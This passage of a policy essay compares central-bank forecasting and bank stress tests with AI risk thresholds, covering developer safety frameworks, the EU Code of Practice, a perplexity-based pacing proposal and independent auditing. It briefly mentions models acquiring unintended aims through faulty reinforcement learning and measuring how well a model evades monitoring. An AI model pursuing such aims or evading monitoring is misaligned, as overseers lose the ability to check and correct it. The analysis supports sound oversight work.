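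The American test of 2009 has a much better reputation. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors examined the 19 largest bank holding companies, estimated that they could lose about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. Most of those banks raised it from private investors, and confidence in the banking system improved.

The economic scenario was not especially harsh. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and the actual figures were 9.3% and 9.6%. The loss estimates were more severe, with banks losing about 9% of their loans over two years, a higher rate than in the 1930s. Supervisors also published each bank's estimated losses by type of loan, so investors could judge whether the figures were believable.

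The biggest difference was probably that the US Treasury had promised to supply any capital that banks could not raise themselves, so supervisors could report a large shortfall without causing a panic. The European Banking Authority had no such fund, and a finding that many banks needed capital could have set off the crisis the Authority was trying to prevent. However, European banks had raised about €50 billion in the months before the 2011 results, partly because they knew the test was coming.

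The American success is hard to attribute to the test alone. The government was also guaranteeing bank debt, the Federal Reserve was lending on a huge scale, and the economy began to recover within months. No one found out whether the banks would have survived the full scenario.

### Telling the causes apart

When a numerical commitment fails, the institution needs to know which part of it was wrong. Supervisors can split a stress test's error the way the Bank of England split its 2021 inflation error. Suppose house prices fall by 30%, further than the scenario assumed, and the invented bank loses $8.5 billion instead of the predicted $4 billion. If supervisors rerun the old model with the actual fall, it predicts a loss of $5.5 billion. The mild scenario therefore accounts for $1.5 billion of the error, and the model for the other $3 billion.

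| Cause | Main examples | What might have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast of the indicator | Unemployment thresholds; Australia's 2024 date | Revising the expected date with every forecast, and making no other promise that depends on it |
| Indicator no longer tracks what matters | Unemployment thresholds; Dexia's capital ratio | A second indicator that uses different evidence |
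| Scenario too mild | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; Dexia | Including events that investors or outside experts already fear |
| Model not updated | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Regular comparison with actual losses, and a deadline for revision |

A wrong forecast of an indicator does the least harm when the commitment depends on the indicator itself rather than on a predicted date. The MPC misjudged by more than two years when its indicator would reach the threshold, without having to break its promise. The Reserve Bank of Australia also made a forecasting error, but it had put a date in its guidance and tied a bond target to it.

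An indicator that has stopped tracking what matters is harder to notice, because the number can look reassuring, as Dexia's capital ratio did. The unemployment thresholds did little damage because both committees had kept the right to look at other evidence. But the same freedom would let a reluctant institution find a reason to wait. The central banks could end their promise early if inflation threatened, and nothing forced them to raise rates when unemployment reached the threshold.

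A minimum capital ratio leaves less room for excuses when a bank would rather not raise money, but it also means an error in the scenario or model directly affects the result. An AI developer that commits to act at a certain test score faces the same choice between a rule it can reinterpret and one that may be wrong.

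## Risk thresholds for advanced AI

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to act, for example by restricting access to a model once it solves 60% of a hacking test. A risk threshold is based on expected harm, such as a promise not to release a model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Testers can measure a model's score in days, but the score doesn't show how much harm to expect. An estimate of harm addresses the real concern, but the evidence for it is much weaker. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capability thresholds are more common in developers' safety frameworks.

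### From a limit on harm to a test score

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how a risk threshold can help to set a capability threshold. Someone decides how much harm is tolerable, and a risk model gives the capability level that would cause that much harm. The developer then tests for that capability, which is easier to evaluate than the risk itself.

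In the earlier invented example, 2% of cyberattacks succeed without AI, and expected harm is $20 million a year. Suppose a regulator will accept another $30 million a year in expected harm from AI. Each extra percentage point in the success rate adds $10 million, so the highest acceptable success rate is 5%. If experts think attackers would reach 5% with the help of a system that scores 60% on a hacking test, the capability threshold is a score of 60% on that test.

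The answer also depends on who can use the system. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI adds by a factor that depends on the type of release and equals 1 for a service open to the public. The other factors in the table are invented. In the table, experts expect success rates of 3%, 5% and 8% for test scores of 40%, 60% and 80%, respectively.

| Type of release | Factor | Highest acceptable success rate | Capability threshold |
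|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify the model | 1.5 | 4% | 50% |
| Public service | 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Vetted customers only | 0.5 | 8% | 80% |

A model that scores 70% would therefore be acceptable for vetted customers but too dangerous for a public service. Anterola and colleagues chose their factors for illustration and regard the evidence on release types as the weakest part of their cyber model.

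### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute from the official text, requires developers who sign the Code to estimate the probability and severity of each severe risk, though they may do so in words. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may proceed with a model only if it is.

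For that decision, signatories define tiers based on what a model can do. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Signatories may add risk estimates to the tiers but don't have to. A developer can therefore estimate a probability, as the Code requires, without setting any limit on it.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for tests that missed some of a model's ability, improvements after the test, users who get around safeguards, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Bank of England similarly uses past errors to set the width of its fan chart. The Code doesn't set a size for the margin. In the example above, a developer whose earlier tests had understated ability by up to 10 points could act at 50% instead of 60%.

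Finally, signatories must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

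California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define catastrophic risk by severity. Anterola and colleagues summarise the shared definition as a risk that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes no minimum probability for the events that developers must consider.

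California's definition also counts property damage from a single incident, whereas most risk models estimate a yearly total. Thirty separate attacks that each caused $50 million of damage would total $1.5 billion without meeting the definition. To compare an estimate with the law, a risk modeller therefore needs the probability of one very large loss rather than the expected annual harm.

### What the developers promise

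Sixteen AI developers committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the developers reduced them. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count of twelve published safety policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

The table paraphrases the thresholds for cyberattacks that Anterola and colleagues quoted from three developers' frameworks in July 2026.

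| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws |
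| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |

None of these thresholds contains a probability. Google DeepMind's comes closest, since it refers to expected harm, but it gives no figure for "severe". OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, even if both companies ran the same tests.

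The previous version of Anthropic's framework described the cyber abilities that worried the company but put off setting a threshold and safeguards for them. Version 3.0 dropped the category. The company still tests for these abilities, but the framework does not require it to act, whatever the results.

Developers have also acted before they were sure a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Acting when a developer can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold is much stricter than waiting until the model probably has.

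Anterola and colleagues propose a different kind of threshold for AI that automates AI research, because such a system could lead to harm in too many ways to model separately. They would measure the pace of AI progress, establish its usual trend, and act when a model clearly breaks the trend. They think such a rule would cover the wording that all three companies already use. However, the rule may miss a gradual acceleration. If assessors recalculate the trend every year, each new model may look normal because the trend has also become faster.

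### Whether to set a number

Aviation has a numerical risk threshold. Murray and colleagues describe how the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. They argue that a number lets a regulator enforce a limit and compare AI with better-understood dangers. Numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree and whether a prediction was wrong. A prediction that cyber losses will rise tenfold is clearly wrong if they barely change, while a prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to fault.

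*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* usefully suggests that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Thresholds that use phrases such as "severe scale" and "reasonably hardened targets" seem unlikely to meet this standard.

The main argument against a numerical threshold is that the risk estimates are poor. For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues could not justify one. Jackson and colleagues add that the methods used in aviation and nuclear power assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. AI systems do many different things in open-ended settings, so nobody can write a complete list. An aviation regulator can also count flights and test each part separately, while nobody has a reliable count of attempted cyberattacks.

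A poor estimate can also look precise, but test scores have the same problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so a small rise in a score may be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. A threshold of 60% on a hacking test looks exact, but it depends on a guess about what attackers could do with a system that reaches it.

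A developer that earns revenue from releasing an AI model has a reason to prefer low estimates of its risk, and it can choose slightly lower figures at many points in a risk model. Independent audits would help, but an auditor may find each choice defensible on its own even if together they understate the risk.

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power and finance, and found that all combine probability estimates with absolute rules against unacceptable events. They suggest that AI developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. At present, it seems wiser to use a numerical risk threshold to set capability thresholds than to base release decisions directly on it. This approach still requires developers to state how much harm they would accept, but makes it less likely that an error in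 the risk model alone will determine whether a system is released.

### One estimate, different verdicts

Suppose the limit for some catastrophe is a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer's risk model produces a lognormal distribution for the annual probability, meaning that the probability's natural logarithm is normally distributed. The median is 3 in 100,000 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.5, so moving one standard deviation from the median multiplies or divides the probability by about 4.5.

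| Statistic | Value | Compared with the limit of 10 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Mean | 9.2 in 100,000 | Barely passes |
| 95th percentile | 35 in 100,000 | Fails |
| Chance that the true probability exceeds the limit | 21% | Depends on how sure the regulator wants to be |

The mean is about 3.1 times the median (exp(1.5²/2)). The 95th percentile is about 11.8 times the median, because it lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale.

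A rule that the risk must be below 1 in 10,000 doesn't settle whether this model passes unless it also specifies whether the limit applies to the median or the mean. The median is a poor choice because it stays the same however bad the worst possibilities are. The mean is the natural choice for a single decision because it is the probability of catastrophe that someone who accepts the whole distribution should use. But about three-quarters of the mean comes from the 21% of the distribution above the limit, where experts have the least evidence.

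The verdict is also very sensitive to its inputs. The mean would exceed the limit if the standard deviation were 1.56 instead of 1.5, or if the median were 3.3 in 100,000 instead of 3. Experts cannot judge such small differences when their own 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, covers a factor of about 140. A developer that wanted to pass could do so without falsifying anything, by leaving out its most worried expert or assuming that errors in different steps are unrelated.

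Regulators should therefore choose which statistic to compare with the limit before anyone makes the estimate. They could also use two statistics. If the mean is above the limit, the developer does not release the model. If only the 95th percentile is above it, the developer adds safeguards or gathers more evidence before releasing the model.

Someone also has to decide whether the limit applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry. The Code's drafters assumed that its rules on severe risks would cover about 5 to 15 developers. If five developers each added 3 in 100,000 to the annual risk, each would be well within the limit, but together they would add 15 in 100,000. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI accounts for other companies' behaviour by assessing "marginal risk", the risk its model adds to what already exists. That is a sensible way to compare releases, but it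 can't keep the total risk below a limit.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a capability threshold that can be applied without estimating harm. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they want.

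Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage. Researchers average −log(*p*) over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This average is called the loss, and perplexity is exp(loss), so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

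In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own scores and proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

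*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

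OpenAI's own perplexity figures support the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that they changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of the progress during that time. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would slow developers more now than it would have then.

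Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that models anyone can download, compared at the same perplexity, still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a one-year limit would still allow about six months' worth of progress at the present rate. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, partly because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

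Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

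Even honest developers could get different perplexity figures, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 2,000. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of 7.4, while one that divides it into 800 has an average loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for comparing companies.

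Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give a model aims its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is once all its training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

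Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms and worry that companies would store up improvements and apply them all at once if the limit ended. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary limit would give more time and companies could add other measures later. This seems a fair judgment of perplexity as one measure among several, though on its own it would miss too much of what makes a model dangerous.

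Anthropic has adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A waiting period is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but its length doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is.

### How these thresholds could fail

The unemployment thresholds and bank stress tests failed because forecasts were wrong, indicators stopped tracking what mattered, scenarios were too mild, and nobody updated the models. AI thresholds could fail for the same four reasons, though they are not equally vulnerable to each.

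A wrong forecast of when a threshold will be reached could do more harm in AI than it did in monetary policy. When unemployment fell sooner than forecast, the MPC only had to meet and reconsider. A developer needs working safeguards on the day its model reaches the threshold. AI matched a strong team of virologists more than five years before most forecasters expected, and a developer that had planned around that forecast would have had to delay its model or release it without safeguards. Anthropic recently chose to delay pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. The forecasts that the EU Code requires would be most useful if developers had safeguards ready by an early date in the forecast range instead of the middle one.

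The greatest weakness of risk thresholds is probably that their indicators can stop tracking harm. Perplexity failed to track ability for nearly three years, and AI passed a written virology test without measurably helping novices in the laboratory. A threshold can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In the example at the start of this section, a public system that scored 60% added $30 million of expected harm a year. If the number of attempted attacks doubled, the same system would add $60 million with the same score. Developers therefore need to monitor attacks as well as test scores.

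Developers also choose their own scenarios, and the EU Code lets them decide how many to include and in how much detail. A risk model with fewer routes to harm will usually give a lower estimate of total risk. Omitting a whole category has a larger effect, because a framework without a cyber threshold can't require action on cyber risk, however capable the AI model becomes. The Code partly prevents such omissions by requiring every signatory to define capability tiers for certain named risks, including cyberattacks.

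The Code's rules for updating are better than those for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose regulator never changed its model. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. But at recent rates, the length of task that an AI system can complete would more than triple between annual reviews. Signatories already have to carry out a full risk assessment before they release a model, and they could check at the same time whether the attack numbers and success rates behind each threshold are still correct.

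## Who makes the forecast and who checks it

A developer that reviews its own risk thresholds benefits from a reassuring answer. Central banks have a milder version of this problem. Policymakers would rather publish a forecast in which their interest rate decision succeeds, and they may also want to use the forecast to send investors a message. How strong these temptations are depends on who signs the forecast and who can examine the work behind it afterwards.

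### Who signs the forecast

The Federal Reserve's staff do not vote on interest rates, and their forecasts stay confidential for about five years. They therefore have little reason to use the forecasts to send signals to outsiders, but outsiders cannot question the forecasts while they can still affect policy.

The policymakers publish individual projections anonymously every quarter. Each policymaker assumes the interest rates he or she thinks appropriate, and someone who assumes good policy will usually project inflation returning to 2%. The projections are therefore better evidence of what policymakers intend than of what they think could go wrong.

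Investors watch the "dot plot", in which each dot is one policymaker's view of future interest rates. In June 2026 only 18 of the 19 policymakers submitted dots. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reported that the chair, Kevin Warsh, did not. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the dots are more trouble than they are worth. But poor accuracy is a weak reason to stop publishing forecasts, since the committee would still have to act on them and outsiders could no longer examine them. Anonymity is a better argument against the dots, because nobody can ask the policymaker behind a bad one to explain it.

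Sweden's Riksbank publishes its own projected path for interest rates, so its policymakers do not have to hint at their plans through the inflation forecast, as Taylor says MPC members sometimes did. Anyone can later compare the path with their decisions. They could still publish a path to influence markets, for example by projecting rate rises they do not expect to make. If they did this often, the gap between the paths and the decisions would show it.

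Staff at a bank that uses its own path also have to judge how quickly investors will come to believe it. Peter Westaway, a former Bank of England economist, describes this judgment in one of the 28 responses to Bernanke's review collected in Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review*. It matters because, if investors believed a path higher than they had expected, the exchange rate and bond yields would rise at once and share prices would fall. A central bank may be tempted to assume that investors will believe its path immediately.

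Before the Bernanke review, the Bank of England's forecast represented the MPC's "best collective judgement". In its response to the review, the Bank of England (2024) noted that nobody had tightly defined the phrase, but in practice it often meant something close to consensus. Yet each of the nine members votes individually on interest rates and answers for that vote.

Jack Meaning, a Barclays economist who used to work at the Bank, argues in Aikman and Barwell's collection that this led members to bargain over the forecast. One might accept higher wage growth if another accepted lower unemployment, so the forecast could be inconsistent even if each of the nine members' views was consistent. The same can happen without bargaining. Suppose three members decide by majority vote whether to include each of three possible sources of extra inflation, each worth 0.5 percentage points.

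| Extra inflation (points) | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Import prices | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Profit margins | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

All three members expect an extra 1 point of inflation, but their joint forecast adds 1.5.

Under the new arrangement, staff propose a complete baseline and a majority of the MPC has to find it reasonable. Because members judge the forecast as a whole, they are less likely to produce one that none of them believes. The forecast no longer has to represent their own view, so they have less reason to adjust it to support their preferred policy, but also less of a stake in getting it right. Staff may also propose whatever they expect the majority to accept. Outsiders could check for this if the Bank published the staff's original proposal alongside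 the version the MPC approved.

### What Bank watchers thought Bernanke left out

Many contributors to Aikman and Barwell's collection wanted the Bank to go further and give staff full ownership of the forecast. DeAnne Julius, a founding member of the MPC, thought that negotiating a joint forecast every quarter encouraged groupthink and left outside members too little time for their business contacts. Francesca Monti, who once led the Bank's macroeconomic modelling, argued that a staff forecast would separate the models' output from the MPC's judgments, so the Bank could monitor the accuracy of each. Ben Nabarro of Citi, by contrast, thought members needed to agree on a common strategy, and that talking about scenarios could let them avoid doing so.

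Several contributors also regretted that Bernanke did not recommend publishing an interest rate path. MPC members had said they would feel bound by one. Chris Giles of the Financial Times replied that the public and markets in other countries do not treat such paths as promises. Adrian Pagan, an Australian econometrician, pointed out that Australians did treat them as promises. But the Reserve Bank of Australia had named a year in its guidance on rates and tied a bond target to it, so its experience is only weak evidence against a path that the MPC would revise every quarter.

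Giles objected most sharply to the recommendation that staff analyse their errors, because he understood that the Bank would do this in private. The Bank of England has since met much of this objection. It published the code and a technical paper with its January 2026 evaluation, invited criticism of both, and promised further reports. Bank staff still choose which variables to examine and how to explain the errors, but outsiders can now rerun the statistical tests.

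Two contributors wanted regular reviews. Katharine Neiss of PGIM proposed that the Bank review its own framework on a fixed schedule, perhaps every five years. Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics wanted Parliament's Treasury Committee to commission the reviews, also every five years, and to give reviewers the same access to staff that Bernanke had.

Wood's version is stronger because whoever commissions a review chooses its question. The Bank's governing board commissioned Bernanke's review, and Giles thought he recommended mostly what the Bank's executives already wanted. Kourentzes and Fildes also call the review too narrow and say it neglected existing forecasting research. They add that researchers in general have paid little attention to how an organisation's culture, habits and software affect its forecasts.

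Even so, Bernanke found things that outsiders could not have learned from publications. Wood notes that outside economists had relied on the Bank's published COMPASS results to work out how the MPC would react to news. But Bernanke revealed that staff no longer used the model to estimate the effects of interest rate changes. A published model is therefore of limited use to outsiders unless they know whether anyone relies on it.

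### Rules for checking a model

Commercial banks use models to estimate their losses and set their capital, so they too have a reason to prefer low estimates. From 2011, American supervisors addressed this through guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

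Its main principle is "effective challenge", which means that objective experts should examine a model critically throughout its life. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to get them fixed. When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the agencies advise comparing its results with outcomes to see how good the judgment was.

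The guidance isn't binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, so a bank that used a language model to simulate experts would have to devise its own controls. The agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026).

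British supervisors are more specific about human adjustments. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) applies to banks that use their own models to calculate required capital. These banks should have someone independent review every adjustment to a model's output, and should show decision-makers the results with and without the adjustments. If they keep making the same kind of adjustment, they should consider whether the model is faulty.

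This closely resembles Bernanke's advice to the Bank of England about its own forecast. The Authority is part of the Bank, and its principles took effect in May 2024, five weeks after he published his review. The Bank had therefore already developed much of the discipline its own forecasters needed, but for the firms it supervises.

American and British regulators differ on how independent validators must be. The American agencies hold that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, regardless of organisational structure. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to report separately from the model's developers and owners, and to have no stake in whether the bank approves the model. The British approach seems better suited to AI risk. A bank can eventually compare a loss model with actual losses and find out if its validators were too lenient. An AI developer may never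 get that evidence for a forecast of catastrophe, so it has more need to protect its validators from pressure beforehand.

### Who checks an AI developer

Developers know their own systems best, so a good risk estimate is hard to make without them. But they benefit from a low estimate, and small choices in their favour compound. If a risk model multiplies six numbers and the developer sets each one 20% below its best estimate, the result is about 26% (0.8⁶) of what it should be. An expected harm of $60 million a year becomes about $16 million.

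An auditor who accepts any number within 25% of the best estimate would approve all six. She should also check whether the choices err in the same direction. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, all six would be low only once in 64 cases. The pattern would justify asking the developer to explain, though it would not prove bias, because honest experts can share a mistake.

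Several kinds of outside check already exist. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to have qualified outsiders test their models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests new models, but only with the developer's cooperation. These testers mostly measure what a model can do, so a developer could accept all their results and still choose low figures for the number of attackers or the damage they would cause.

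An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls this the first such requirement in an American state. The audits will improve risk estimates only if auditors can question the numbers in a risk model as well as check that the developer followed its own procedures.

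International panels can describe where researchers agree, which no single developer can do credibly. The International AI Safety Report reviews the published evidence, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI. Because such panels rely largely on published work, they cannot easily check a company's estimate for a model it is about to release.

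### Who should build and update risk models

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where experts did not settle who should be responsible for AI risk models. Some argued that because developers have the evidence and create the risk, they should at least build the baseline models. Outside evaluators would then challenge or extend these models with their own information.

Participants agreed that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. One way to prevent this is to draw auditors from a pool, and Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment. An auditor the developer did not choose has less reason to be lenient in the hope of being rehired. The pool may be small, however, because few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons.

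The workshop also considered insurers, product-testing laboratories and standards bodies as models to follow. Insurers have an incentive not to underestimate a risk, because an insurer that does so charges too little and later pays the claims. But an insurer can lose no more than its capital, so it has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse.

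A forecast is hard to validate when the event has never happened. Participants suggested varying an uncertain input to see how much the result changes. If doubling one probability barely affects the total, an error in that probability matters little. Reviewers could also check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when the model uses estimates from different groups of experts. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, but reviewers can use them to find where better evidence would help most.

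For updating, Jackson and colleagues propose a register that lists the assumption behind each number, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. Most participants thought that revisions should follow new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, and not only a schedule. No single organisation would see all the triggers, because developers hold the usage logs while security firms and governments know more about attackers.

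Airlines faced a similar difficulty. They hesitated to report safety problems directly to their regulator, so NASA, which does not regulate them, runs a confidential reporting system for aviation. Workshop participants wanted a similar trusted third party for AI, independent of both government and industry.

They also saw some appeal in a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings together the results of many independently built models. But the IPCC works by consensus, and Jackson and colleagues report that this has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. An AI panel would face the same pressure from companies as well as governments. It could limit the damage by publishing the full range of the models' results beside its agreed summary, so that readers could still see any worrying results that a cautious summary left out.

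### How much to disclose

Publishing a detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker, particularly if the model shows which step is hardest and how an AI system would make it easier. The Bank of England does not face this risk when it publishes the code it uses to evaluate its forecasts. The risk is a serious objection to publishing whole risk models, but it applies much less to their overall results, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from an estimate that a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening next year.

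Workshop participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which different audiences receive different amounts of detail. The table shows one way of doing this.

| Information | Audience |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate, time horizon and any predictions that events can test | Everyone |
| Structure of the model and its main assumptions, without sensitive steps | Everyone |
| Probability of each step and the evidence for it | Auditors and government institutes |
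| Detailed attack scenarios and flaws that nobody has fixed | People with security clearance |

Jackson and colleagues report that participants often considered a model's structure more useful to share than its individual numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. That is reasonable for people building another model. But nobody can judge a forecaster's calibration from the model's structure alone, so the public should also get the overall estimates and the predictions that can be checked against events.

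Developers could also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. The Federal Reserve's delayed release of its staff forecasts suggests a partial remedy, because a delay can protect sensitive information without hiding a forecaster's record permanently. A developer could release most of a risk model once newer systems had overtaken the one it described, withholding only the details that were still dangerous. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the file on the day it made the estimate, to prove later that nobody had altered the model.

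Legal risk may discourage disclosure even to trusted bodies. A developer that reports a dangerous scenario before it has a fix creates evidence that someone could later use against it in court. Participants suggested safe harbours to protect people who report such risks in good faith. The protection should cover the report but not the release of the system. Otherwise a developer could report a danger, release the system anyway and escape liability for the harm.

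### What developers could copy now

Developers could adopt several central banking practices without a new law or institution. They could show their boards each risk estimate with and without managers' adjustments, as British banks should do with their loss models. They could give their internal validators a separate reporting line and pay that does not depend on a release date. They could publish an evaluation of their capability forecasts every year, with the code, since these forecasts can be tested and reveal little to attackers. They could also commission an outside review with full access to staff, as the Bank of England's governing board did.

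Other practices need a body that the company does not control. A company can narrow the terms of a review it commissions, or decide not to commission another. A regulator or legislature would have to guarantee regular reviews on questions the company did not choose.

Comparisons between companies also need an outside organiser. In Aikman and Barwell's collection, Richard Davies of the London School of Economics proposes that British forecasting institutions run their different models on the same data, over the same period and with as little judgment as possible. An independent body could similarly give several developers' risk models the same test results and the same estimate of attempted attacks. If one model then forecast a tenth of the harm the others did, the difference would have to come from the model.

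The most valuable independent body might be one that counts attacks and losses. The Bank of England forecasts inflation, but the statistics office measures it, so the Bank cannot improve its record by choosing how inflation is measured. AI developers have no equivalent. Until they do, even an honest auditor will struggle to tell whether an estimate of harm was too low.
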